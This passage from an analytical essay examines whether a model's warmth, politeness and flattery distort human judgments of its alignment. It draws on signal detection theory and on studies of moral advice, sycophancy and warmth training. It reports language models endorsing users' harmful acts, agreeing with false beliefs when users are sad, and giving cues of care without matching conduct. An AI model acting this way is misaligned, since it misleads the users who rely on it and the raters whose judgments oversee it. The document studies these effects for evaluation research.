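The formula assumes that a warm manner adds the same amount to every model's score, whether the model is honest or not. Warmth might instead make raters worse at telling honest models from dishonest ones. Researchers can separate the two effects using signal detection theory.

Suppose that raters read a batch of answers and flag those that contain misconduct. Their hit rate is the share of bad answers that they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that they flag by mistake. The theory assumes that each answer gives an impression of wrongness, that the impression is stronger on average for bad answers, and that raters flag an answer when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

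$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A larger *d′* means greater sensitivity, or skill at telling bad answers from good ones. The threshold is a separate quantity, which the table gives as standard deviations above the average good answer. The percentages are invented.

| Answers and raters | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold |
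|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain manner | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Kind manner, lenient raters | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| Kind manner, less sensitive raters | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.84 |

In both of the lower rows, kindness doubles the share of bad answers that raters miss, from 20% to 40%. The lenient raters have become less willing to call an answer bad. They still tell good answers from bad almost as well as before, and they wrongly flag far fewer good ones. For the less sensitive raters, kindness has made bad answers look more like good ones, so they miss more bad answers without wrongly flagging fewer good ones.

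An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't distinguish lenient raters from less sensitive ones. If 100 answers in a batch of 1,000 are bad, each group catches 60 of them, but the lenient group also flags 72 good answers, while the less sensitive group flags 180.

Leniency is easier to correct. A researcher can collect graded scores in place of yes-or-no verdicts and then move the cut-off. If all the models have the same manner, leniency needn't change their order either. It does harm when one model is kinder than the rest, as in the ranking example, where the kinder model got a bonus that it hadn't earned. Lost sensitivity is harder to repair, because no choice of cut-off can put back information that the ratings don't contain. To represent it, the formula needs another term:

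$$J = a + bA + cS - kAS + \text{error}$$

Conduct now has a weight of *b* − *kS*, which shrinks as the manner becomes more pleasing. If *b* is 5 and *k* is 0.5, for example, raising warmth from 2 to 5 lowers the weight of honesty from 4 to 2.5.

The health workers in Rajasthan may have shown both effects. Leniency alone could explain why they trusted bad advice from the peer stories, but not why their trust tracked quality more closely with the official voice, which looks like a difference in sensitivity. Many lay readers have so little sensitivity that a social response could hardly reduce it. The participants who could barely tell correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones had a *d′* of roughly 0.17.

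### The argument and the objections to it

The argument that social responses make people misjudge alignment has four steps:

1. People respond socially to cues in a model's text.
2. Those responses change how aligned they judge the model to be.
3. A model can produce the cues without the conduct that they suggest.
4. Judgments of alignment therefore mislead.

The conclusion is too strong, because the other three claims show only that judgments *can* mislead. How often they do depends on the size of *c* and on how often manner and conduct differ in the models people actually compare.

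The failed replication of the politeness experiment is a problem for the claim that people are automatically courteous to any computer, but it does not show that people never respond socially to models. The argument here does not require the response to be automatic, and a rater may be aware of being touched by a chatbot's sympathy. Chatbots also offer far more social cues than the desktop tutor did. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists emotional expressions, personal viewpoints and displays of confidence among the features that lead people to see a language model as human-like, particularly when it gives moral advice.

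It is harder to show that a social response affects the judgment of alignment. There is decent evidence that people can like a model without letting that affect their judgment of its honesty. In one study, raters who had a favourite on style mostly had none on safety. In another, people still liked an AI advisor that they suspected of misleading them. In both studies the researchers asked separate questions, which may have prompted people to separate their answers. Voters on a website who choose only which response is better have no reason to set their liking aside.

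A defender of the raters could also argue that a model that learns the cues of considerate writing may become more considerate in substance too. This is plausible because training a model narrowly on harmful medical advice can lead to harmful conduct in unrelated areas, and good habits might spread in the same way. But training for warmth can also lower accuracy, so developers can't assume that a model's manner and substance improve together.

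A likeable model can also do harm. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants talked with a control chatbot and with another designed to push people towards immoral judgments. They then rated both on 9-point scales, with no significant difference in how much they liked the two chatbots or how convincing they found them. The paper infers that participants were unaware of the influence, but the ratings don't establish this, because a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it. With 53 participants, the test could also have missed a modest difference. Still, how much participants liked the chatbots gave them little or no warning that one was influencing their views.

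### Care as an intended value

The most basic objection is that raters who reward kindness aren't being misled, because kindness is one of developers' goals. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values: care, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and human agency. If a company intends its model to be caring, a judge who prefers the caring answer seems to be judging alignment correctly.

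How much this matters depends on what care means. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Most of this concerns conduct rather than manner. A chatbot that asks what other medicines a patient takes before it recommends a painkiller is attending to the patient's circumstances, even if it asks curtly. Adding good wishes to a dangerous dose is not attending to them. But social norms include some courtesy, so care is partly a matter of manner too.

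The same update retired most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style and left style to adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change. OpenAI cut back or removed passages on kindness and loving humanity, treating them as style guidance, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. That is a fair complaint about the document, because a model that loved humanity would presumably act differently from one that didn't. But it doesn't help a rater much, because affectionate sentences are the easiest part of loving humanity to imitate.

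A style that adapts to each user's taste is also weaker evidence of how a model behaves. If the model learns the tone a person enjoys, that person's enjoyment mostly reflects their own preferences. The Spec limits this kind of adaptation. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear.

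Someone who counts courtesy as part of alignment can accept nearly everything in the formula except that *c* should be zero, but they would then have to say what it should be. In the invented example, one point of warmth makes up for 6 percentage points of honesty (0.3 divided by 5). Few people seem likely to choose that exchange rate if asked directly, but raters who give a single overall score never see the rate their judgments imply.

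### Moral verdicts on machine-written text

Some of the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people judge the moral reasoning of language models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues adapted the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. They also asked whose answers were better.

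The team had 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 then answered the same questions, and the team kept its first attempt at each. 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

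For each quality, participants could choose GPT-4's answer, the student's answer or neither. On average, they chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in about three more pairs than they chose the student. GPT-4 led by 1.5 pairs on trustworthiness and 1.2 on virtue, and the two were level on compassion.

Participants rated GPT-4 as more virtuous but no more compassionate, so they don't seem to have been responding to warmth. An impression of competence may have raised its moral ratings, since its widest leads were on intelligence and rationality. The word "I" can't explain the result, because Aharoni and colleagues deleted phrases such as "in my opinion" from both sets of answers and corrected the grammar so that participants would judge the content.

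Aharoni and colleagues couldn't remove everything that might count as style. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the human answers, and used different vocabulary. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had hurt someone innocent to feed an addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemned the robber for the effect on his victim and for his motive. Citing rights could be a more impressive way to make the same point, or it could give a further reason why robbery is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that style and content may be hard to separate even in principle. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the perceived superiority to style.

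When the researchers asked who had written the answers, only seven participants suggested a machine. The ratings therefore show how people judge this kind of prose when they think a human wrote it, and aren't evidence that anyone gave a machine credit because it seemed like a person.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, as Scientific American also reported. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o may have given better advice,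 or similar advice in a more agreeable form, and ratings of the finished text can't show which.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his writing. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. Their raters were members of the public, business students, and a panel of scholars and clergy. When raters scored one piece of advice at a time, the model's average for usefulness was only 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to choose between the model's advice and Appiah's, they chose the model's 57% of the time. The public chose it in 60% of cases, the panel in 56% and the business students in 51%, and only the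 public's preference was statistically significant.

The model's advantage was thus small once its prose resembled Appiah's. That would make sense if style accounted for some of the preference that Dillion and colleagues found. But the two teams used different models and different questions, and usefulness isn't the same as morality. Meincke and colleagues say that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together, and that future research should separate the two.

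Their main experiment, with 642 people, isolated the effect of knowing the source. Participants who didn't know the source chose the model's advice 53.7% of the time, while those who saw accurate labels on the same texts chose it 46.8% of the time. Before seeing any advice, participants chose an AI advisor only 27.4% of the time. People who know they are dealing with a machine may therefore judge it less favourably, which counteracts any extra credit they give it for its manner.

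*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) comes closer to testing manner itself. Participants read moral justifications by people and by language models, said whether they agreed with each one, and guessed who had written it. When the researchers made the models' text sound more human, participants identified the author correctly less than 60% of the time, not far above chance, but the gap in agreement between human and machine justifications stayed the same. First-person wording also influenced people's guesses about authorship, but linguistic features like this did not predict agreement.

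*A moral Turing test*, a later paper on the same question, reports that people agreed more with justifications they believed to be human, whoever had actually written them. People may assume that a justification they like came from a person, or they may favor text that sounds human. The experiment with more human-sounding text fits the first explanation better, because the change altered people's guesses about who wrote the text but did not change the gap in agreement.

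A humanlike body is a stronger cue than a pronoun. In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi, a model trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but faulted Delphi for not justifying its decisions and were hesitant to rely on such a system in future. Because both versions scored highly, the robot's body may have had little room to raise the ratings, so the result is weak evidence that bodies don't matter.

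The effect of a tone may also vary with the situation. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* quotes Zhang, who studied reactions to chatbots in moral dilemmas. Zhang's main conclusion is that neither the warmest nor the most professional tone is always the most trustworthy, and that the style has to suit the moral situation. If so, *c* is positive in some conversations and negative in others.

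These are judgments of virtue, usefulness, trustworthiness or agreement, which are related to alignment but narrower or vaguer. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure value alignment indirectly. They gave models 20 everyday situations in a family home and asked 222 people, on a scale from 1 to 10, "How much do you agree with this response?" GPT-4 averaged 8.2. The researchers chose the question's wording partly to avoid having to explain value alignment to the participants.

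In one of the situations, a mother asks how her party went after some guests disliked the food. GPT-3 wrote that it would tell her "honestly, but also in a kind and constructive way". Almost anyone could agree with that, but a rater who gives it a high mark is approving a description of honest, kind feedback without having seen what GPT-3 would tell her about the food.

Abbo and colleagues did not vary the manner of the responses, but *The Moral Turing Test* did. Like their study, it treats agreement as a measure of alignment, so by that standard its null result counts directly against the hypothesis. But agreement is a poor substitute for judging a model's conduct, because people can agree with everything a model writes about why robbery is wrong and learn nothing about whether it would lie to them.

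## Politeness, flattery and agreement

People tend to rate a model more highly when it agrees with them, even when the model is wrong. The studies of moral advice looked instead at whether people agreed with a model.

A man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his flatmate about the washing-up, and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot thanks him for explaining, sympathises about his long week, and concludes that he did nothing wrong. He clicks the thumbs-up, partly because anything less would feel ungrateful after the thanks and sympathy. Those are manner, since they could just as well have introduced advice to apologise. The verdict is conduct, because it answers his question, it may be false, and if he believes it he won't apologise.

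Researchers use "sycophancy" for both flattery and undue agreement, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of the other. Compliments are hard to classify because some also make claims about the subject being discussed. "Your business plan is excellent" is false if the plan is bad, while "great question" claims almost nothing. Praise counts as manner here only when it contains no information about the subject the user raised.

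### Courtesy towards the model

If people are as polite to chatbots as they are to colleagues, the ratings they give inside a chat will be too generous. This is an inference, because the relevant studies measured other things. The same-computer experiment compared ratings given in different places, but it used a desktop tutor, and its effect did not appear in the 2023 replication. People may also give a chatbot a good rating in return for its help. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reported signs of retaliation as well as gratitude, so a model might get a lower rating than it deserves after an unhelpful chat. Either effect would be hard to detect in practice, because an accurate rating of good help would also be high.

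Other research suggests that people are more courteous to each other than to machines. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) told some participants that their interviewer was human and others that it was a computer. Participants did more to engage or appease the supposed human. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, cite work in which users' politeness to an AI system declined over a conversation, and declined faster than politeness between people. Users usually give ratings at the end of a chat, when their politeness would be lowest.

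So the bias is probably small for most users. It could still favor one model over another if users felt more obliged to a friendly chatbot than to a curt one, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

### Praise from a machine

The first experiment on flattery by computers came from the same programme as the politeness study. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked with a computer on a guessing game in which it asked yes-or-no questions and tried to guess which animal the participant had in mind. One group received praise they took to be sincere, a second received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received plain feedback.

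Compared with the plain-feedback group, people who knew the praise was empty still reported a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. Their answers were similar to those of people who believed the praise. Nass's later book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* adds that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, so the praise may have raised their opinion of its ability as well as making them like it.

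With about 14 people per group, the study was nearly as small as the politeness experiment, so it may well exaggerate the advantage of empty praise over plain feedback. The evidence that empty praise works as well as sincere praise is even weaker, because the study only found no significant difference between them, and with groups this small it could easily have missed a large one.

Later studies gave mixed support. Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer added compliments to its feedback for some of them, and Lee reported some results consistent with the original. In *Criticism or Praise?*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf gave 134 people either praise or criticism from a computer and found reactions much like those between humans. A later Japanese study, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* (on how a computer's messages affect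 users' moods and choices), used the guessing game with 60 people to compare flattering, critical and neutral messages. In it, the flattering computer left participants calmer, but they did not rate it especially highly. They liked the critical computer less than the others. The type of message did not affect whether they accepted the computer's suggestion or did what it asked.

If that result is typical, criticism from a computer lowers people's opinion of it more than flattery raises it. An experiment that compares praise only with criticism, as Bracken and colleagues' did, would then show a large apparent effect of praise that is mostly due to the criticism. Research on chatbots has the same problem.

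In ordinary conversations, a machine's politeness may not have the same effect as a person's. Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. They measured how closely each message matched the language of the one before it, which is a common sign of rapport. Between humans, hedges, thanks and apologies were associated with closer matching in the next turn, but when ChatGPT produced them, they were associated with less. This is only weak evidence that people discount a machine's politeness, because the conversations also differed in purpose. Many ChatGPT users wanted a task done, while the human pairs were chatting about set topics.

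None of this early work asked whether participants thought the flattering computer was honest, and liking it needn't mean that they did.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied agreement on a much larger scale. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026) reports that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

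The study used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that a columnist or a Reddit user had already answered. GPT-4o sorted all the answers, and the researchers counted only those that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do. People endorsed the user in 39% of these cases, and the models' average works out at about 87%. The article's "48% more" for this set is therefore a gap in percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

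That figure leaves out answers without a clear verdict. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that these made up more than half of every model's answers. When the team included them in the total, nine of the 11 models still endorsed users more often than people did, and the other two did so less often.

For the second set, the team took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. In every post they chose, readers had blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. A model that answered at random would also clear about half, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

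The results for the third set are more worrying. It contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among answers with a clear verdict, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's model. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so today's leading models may behave differently.

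### What agreement does to ratings

The same article reports three experiments involving 2,405 people in the United States. All three were preregistered, meaning that the team recorded its analysis plans in advance.

In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. He tells his parents that his own wife is six weeks pregnant, then tells his siblings when they become suspicious. His sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas. Reddit's readers had blamed the man, while GPT-4o had cleared him. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed him, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and answered questions.

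In study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as justified and other participants' actions as unjustified. The agreeable version endorsed users about as often as the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

Agreeable replies made participants feel more in the right, by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale in study 2a, 1.6 in study 2b and 1.0 in study 3. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the same studies. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

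Participants also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in studies 2a and 3 they were 13% more willing to use the agreeable model again. Performance trust was 6 to 8% higher and moral trust 6 to 9% higher. The moral trust scale comes close to measuring perceived alignment, since participants use it to rate whether the model is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. In written comments on study 3, participants described the agreeable model as objective or unbiased about as often as the disagreeing one (7% and 8%).

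The disagreeing model wasn't always the better one. In study 3, the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a point, and they instructed the disagreeing model to blame the user whatever had happened. A user who had done nothing wrong would have had good reason to trust it less. The Reddit disputes avoid most of this problem because the blame matched what readers had decided.

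None of the three experiments included a neutral reply. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. So it is impossible to tell how much of the gap in ratings comes from rewarding agreement and how much from penalizing blame. The distinction hardly matters for a developer that trains on such ratings, since the model that agrees gets the higher score either way.

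### The same verdict in two tones

Study 2a is the best test so far of whether a friendly tone inflates such ratings. It had 804 participants and used four possible replies to each dispute, giving each of two verdicts in both a machine-like and a friendly style. GPT-4o rewrote the machine-like replies in the tone of a close friend while keeping the content. The friendly versions opened with "Hey there", for example, and one closed with a heart.

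Style had no significant main effect on any outcome, and its only significant interaction with the verdict was on moral trust. The table sums the coefficients in Cheng and colleagues' preprint to show how much each kind of reply differed, on average, from the machine-like reply that disagreed. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Disagrees, friendly | Agrees, machine-like | Agrees, friendly |
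|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +0.15 | +2.07 | +2.15 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.12 | −1.34 | −1.43 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.26 | +0.64 | +0.48 |
| Performance trust | +0.16 | +0.47 | +0.25 |
| Moral trust | +0.41 | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.23 | +0.83 | +0.49 |

The first two rows show how much the reply influenced people, which barely changed with tone. When a reply told users they were not at fault, a friendly version was no more persuasive than a stiff one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to protect users from the effects of its agreeing with them, which seems right.

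In the last four rows, disagreeing replies scored higher when they were friendly than when they were machine-like, while agreeing replies scored slightly lower. A friendly tone therefore did not simply inflate judgments. Averaged over both verdicts, friendliness added about 0.1 points of moral trust, with a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way.

Friendliness also cancelled the advantage of agreement. In the machine-like style, the reply that cleared the user earned 0.61 points more moral trust than the one that blamed him, but in the friendly style the two were level. Raters stopped penalising the better reply, which blamed the user, once it was kind. This is the opposite of the fear that a pleasant manner makes raters less sensitive to conduct.

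This interaction alone is weak evidence. Its 95% interval runs from −1.16 to −0.10, and it was one of several that the team tested. The estimate also differs between the two versions of the paper. It is −0.63 in the preprint but −0.57 in the *Science* article, and the preprint lists −0.57 for the likelihood of returning. The other ratings show effects in the same direction, but they add little evidence because someone who trusts a reply will usually also rate its quality highly.

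Friendliness may have helped the disagreeing reply mainly by removing an insult. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the disagreeing model as critical but still polite, but the machine-like reply about the pregnancy wasn't very polite. It called the man's actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity was why his sister-in-law might not feel close to the family. The friendly version dropped that remark. The machine-like reply that cleared him was already kind and praised him for being thoughtful, so a friendly rewrite had less to add.

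The friendly disagreeing reply also included a statement that it was important to be honest with him, which could raise its truthfulness rating regardless of tone. Two of the six items on the moral trust scale, "considerate" and "has goodwill", are partly about manner, so a participant who rated the gentler reply as more considerate was describing it correctly. Separate results for "truthful" and "has integrity" would show whether kindness also affected judgments of honesty, but the analysis combines all six items.

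Study 3 casts doubt on whether kindness reliably cancels the advantage of agreement. The researchers told both versions of the model to be polite, respectful and empathic, and the agreeable one still earned 0.45 points more moral trust. The result may differ because the stakes were higher for participants, who were hearing about their own behaviour rather than an imagined man's. The disagreeing model also kept blaming them for eight turns, which politeness might not make up for.

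Study 2a rules out a large general bonus for sounding warm, at least for advice of this kind. A small bonus could still matter on a leaderboard where the models behave almost equally well. The experiment changed only the wording of finished replies, whereas training a model to be warmer can change its verdicts too.

### Lower ratings, the same influence

Study 2b reused the machine-like replies, all written by an AI system, with 801 new participants. This time the researchers told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system.

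Labelling the reply as human rather than AI raised participants' moral trust by 1.09 points, their quality rating by 0.64 and their performance trust by 0.56. But the label had no significant effect on how much the reply influenced them. Participants who thought a machine had written it were about as likely to feel they were in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise, as those who thought a person had.

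The label affected moral trust more than the verdict did, since agreement raised trust by 0.68 points in the same study. Yet this scepticism about AI gave people little protection against its advice. Someone can rate a chatbot low on integrity and still believe it when it says they don't need to apologise to anyone.

The more objective the source seemed to people, the more an agreeable reply convinced them that they were right and the less willing they were to make amends. The researchers measured perceived objectivity but did not vary it, so people may call a source objective after it has persuaded them. Still, the result fits the idea that a plain, neutral voice can make agreement more convincing.

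### Compliments combined with agreement

Sun and Wang tested that idea more directly in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026, first posted in 2025). They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars for about six minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and varied the chatbot's stance and tone. Some versions found out what the participant thought and then argued for that view, while others kept giving both sides. Some used warm encouragement and phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while others stayed formal and avoided praise.

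The main result concerns authenticity, which Sun and Wang measured by asking people whether the chatbot seemed artificial, insincere, or to be pretending to please. The table shows their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean they found the chatbot more authentic.

| | Adopts the user's view | Gives both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

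Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one seem more authentic. Study 2a's moral trust ratings show the same pattern. In both experiments, a friendly tone raised ratings of the model that did not simply take the user's side and lowered ratings of the one that did. The two teams used different topics, formats and measures, which makes the shared pattern more credible than either result alone.

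Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single pleasant signal at face value but grow suspicious of several at once. Their participants' comments support this. Twenty-six people whose chatbot complimented and agreed with them expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". Another participant's chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone because the researchers had instructed it to adopt his view, but he thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

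Participants in the study rated the complimentary versions as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81 out of 7). The paper reports this gap as statistically significant, but given its standard errors, the gap looks no larger than chance would produce. If people barely noticed the compliments, the study can't show much about what strong flattery does. The neutral versions were also more formal, so the result may partly reflect a dislike of chatty agreement.

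The evidence on trust is less direct than the evidence on authenticity. Sun and Wang write in their abstract that the complimentary, agreeing chatbot lost trust, but they infer this from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case authenticity. People who found the chatbot authentic trusted it more. This could be because authenticity creates trust, or because people who already trust a chatbot are less inclined to call it insincere. Complimentary versions also gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone, which was associated with more trust, so compliments may raise trust in one way and lower it in another.

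Whatever the chatbot's tone, people felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when it took their side. They scored 2.1 on a measure of resistance, compared with 2.8 for the balanced versions. This is a problem for evaluating models, because raters who are less inclined to look for flaws will find fewer of them. The conversations didn't significantly change participants' average opinion of self-driving cars, though, so six minutes of agreement seems to have had little effect on their views about a subject in which most had no personal stake.

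These results suggest that raters can sometimes see through obvious flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after finding that it had become overly flattering. A model that agrees just as readily in a measured, professional tone would be harder to detect, and removing the compliments from a model's answers could make its agreement look more sincere.

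## Apparent empathy and warmth

A chatbot can be kind without complimenting people or agreeing with them. Suppose a woman writes that she has failed her third driving test and asks how soon she can take another. The chatbot could reply, "That must feel humiliating after so much practice." This is cognitive empathy, which means working out and naming what someone else feels. It could reply, "I'm heartbroken for you," which is affective empathy, because the chatbot seems to share her feeling. Or it could open with "Hi there, happy to help!", which is warm in tone but doesn't mention her feelings.

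None of these sentences answers her question, but some have more content than others. A model that recognises her humiliation has understood something about her, and a model that understands its users can better do what they intend. Cognitive empathy is therefore partly a matter of how a model behaves. The model can also misread her, since she may just be furious with the examiner. "I'm heartbroken" is a claim about the chatbot, and the cheerful greeting has almost no content.

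### Which kinds of kindness raise trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied warmth, competence and both kinds of empathy in a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Their 115 participants were 21 years old on average, and all knew they were talking to an AI system. Each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

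For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show warmth and competence, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each participant had two exchanges with each of the nine combinations and then rated it on seven-point scales. The other 57 participants did the same with cognitive and affective empathy instead. The table shows how many points the average rating rose from the minimal to the maximal level of each trait.

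| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Competence | no clear effect | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Affective empathy | 0.5 | no clear effect | 1.3 | no clear effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human and raised trust by 0.6 points. Competence raised trust nearly four times as much, so warmth could only partly make up for incompetence. Warmth added about the same amount of trust whether or not the chatbot was competent, so there was no sign that it made participants less sensitive to competence.

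Nearly all of the gain in trust (0.54 of the 0.60 points) came between minimal and medium warmth. Participants may have been penalising a cold chatbot more than rewarding a warm one. Most commercial chatbots are probably at least moderately friendly already, so making them friendlier would likely add little trust.

The result for cognitive empathy may reflect the chatbot's competence. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal barely changed how well participants thought the chatbot understood their perspective (0.3 points), but it made the chatbot seem more competent by 0.8 points. The study defined cognitive empathy for the chatbot partly in terms of the user's goals, so the versions meant to be more empathic may just have given more useful answers.

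Affective empathy made the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer without any detectable gain in trust, so seeming warmer isn't always enough. The warmth instructions may have worked better because they asked for more than a friendly tone, listing trustworthiness and sincerity among the traits of a warm speaker. The chatbot also wrote new answers at each level instead of rephrasing the same ones, so some of the 0.6 points could reflect differences in their content.

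Participants answered one question about trust, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", which doesn't separate moral trust from performance trust. They found the warmest versions more useful and competent than the coldest, so they may have trusted the chatbot's ability more than its honesty.

### Training a model to be warmer

Developers can also train a model to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this with five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama.

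The study started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. After filtering out unsuitable material, it drew 1,617 conversations, balanced across factual questions, creative and technical requests, advice, refusals and everything else. These contained 3,667 ChatGPT replies.

GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to be warmer, with more expressions of empathy, informal language, words like "we", and validation of the user. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and they compared 50 random rewrites with the originals. They then trained each of the five models on the rewritten replies. The models became much warmer during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the versions from the end of the second pass. Human raters confirmed that these versions sounded warmer than the original models.

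The original and warm models then answered questions from four sets:

- TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.
- TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.
- MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the researchers reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative.
- Disinfo, which tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories.

The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three sets and all 125 from Disinfo. GPT-4o marked the answers, and they checked a sample of its marks against human marks.

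The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four question sets, so it overstates the usual effect on a plain question.

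Real users often add something about themselves, so the researchers also tried versions of each question with an extra sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot, or what was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
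|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the article's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he's right. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the gap between the two models, so the effect seems specific to sadness.

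Ibrahim and colleagues had expected something like this. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, especially with a friend who is struggling, and language models learn from what people write. A model that learns to write like a kind friend may also learn to tell white lies. The researchers also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness earlier in the models' training, in which case training for more warmth would strengthen an existing tendency.

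### Was it the warmth?

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Retraining alone therefore can't explain the warm models' extra errors.

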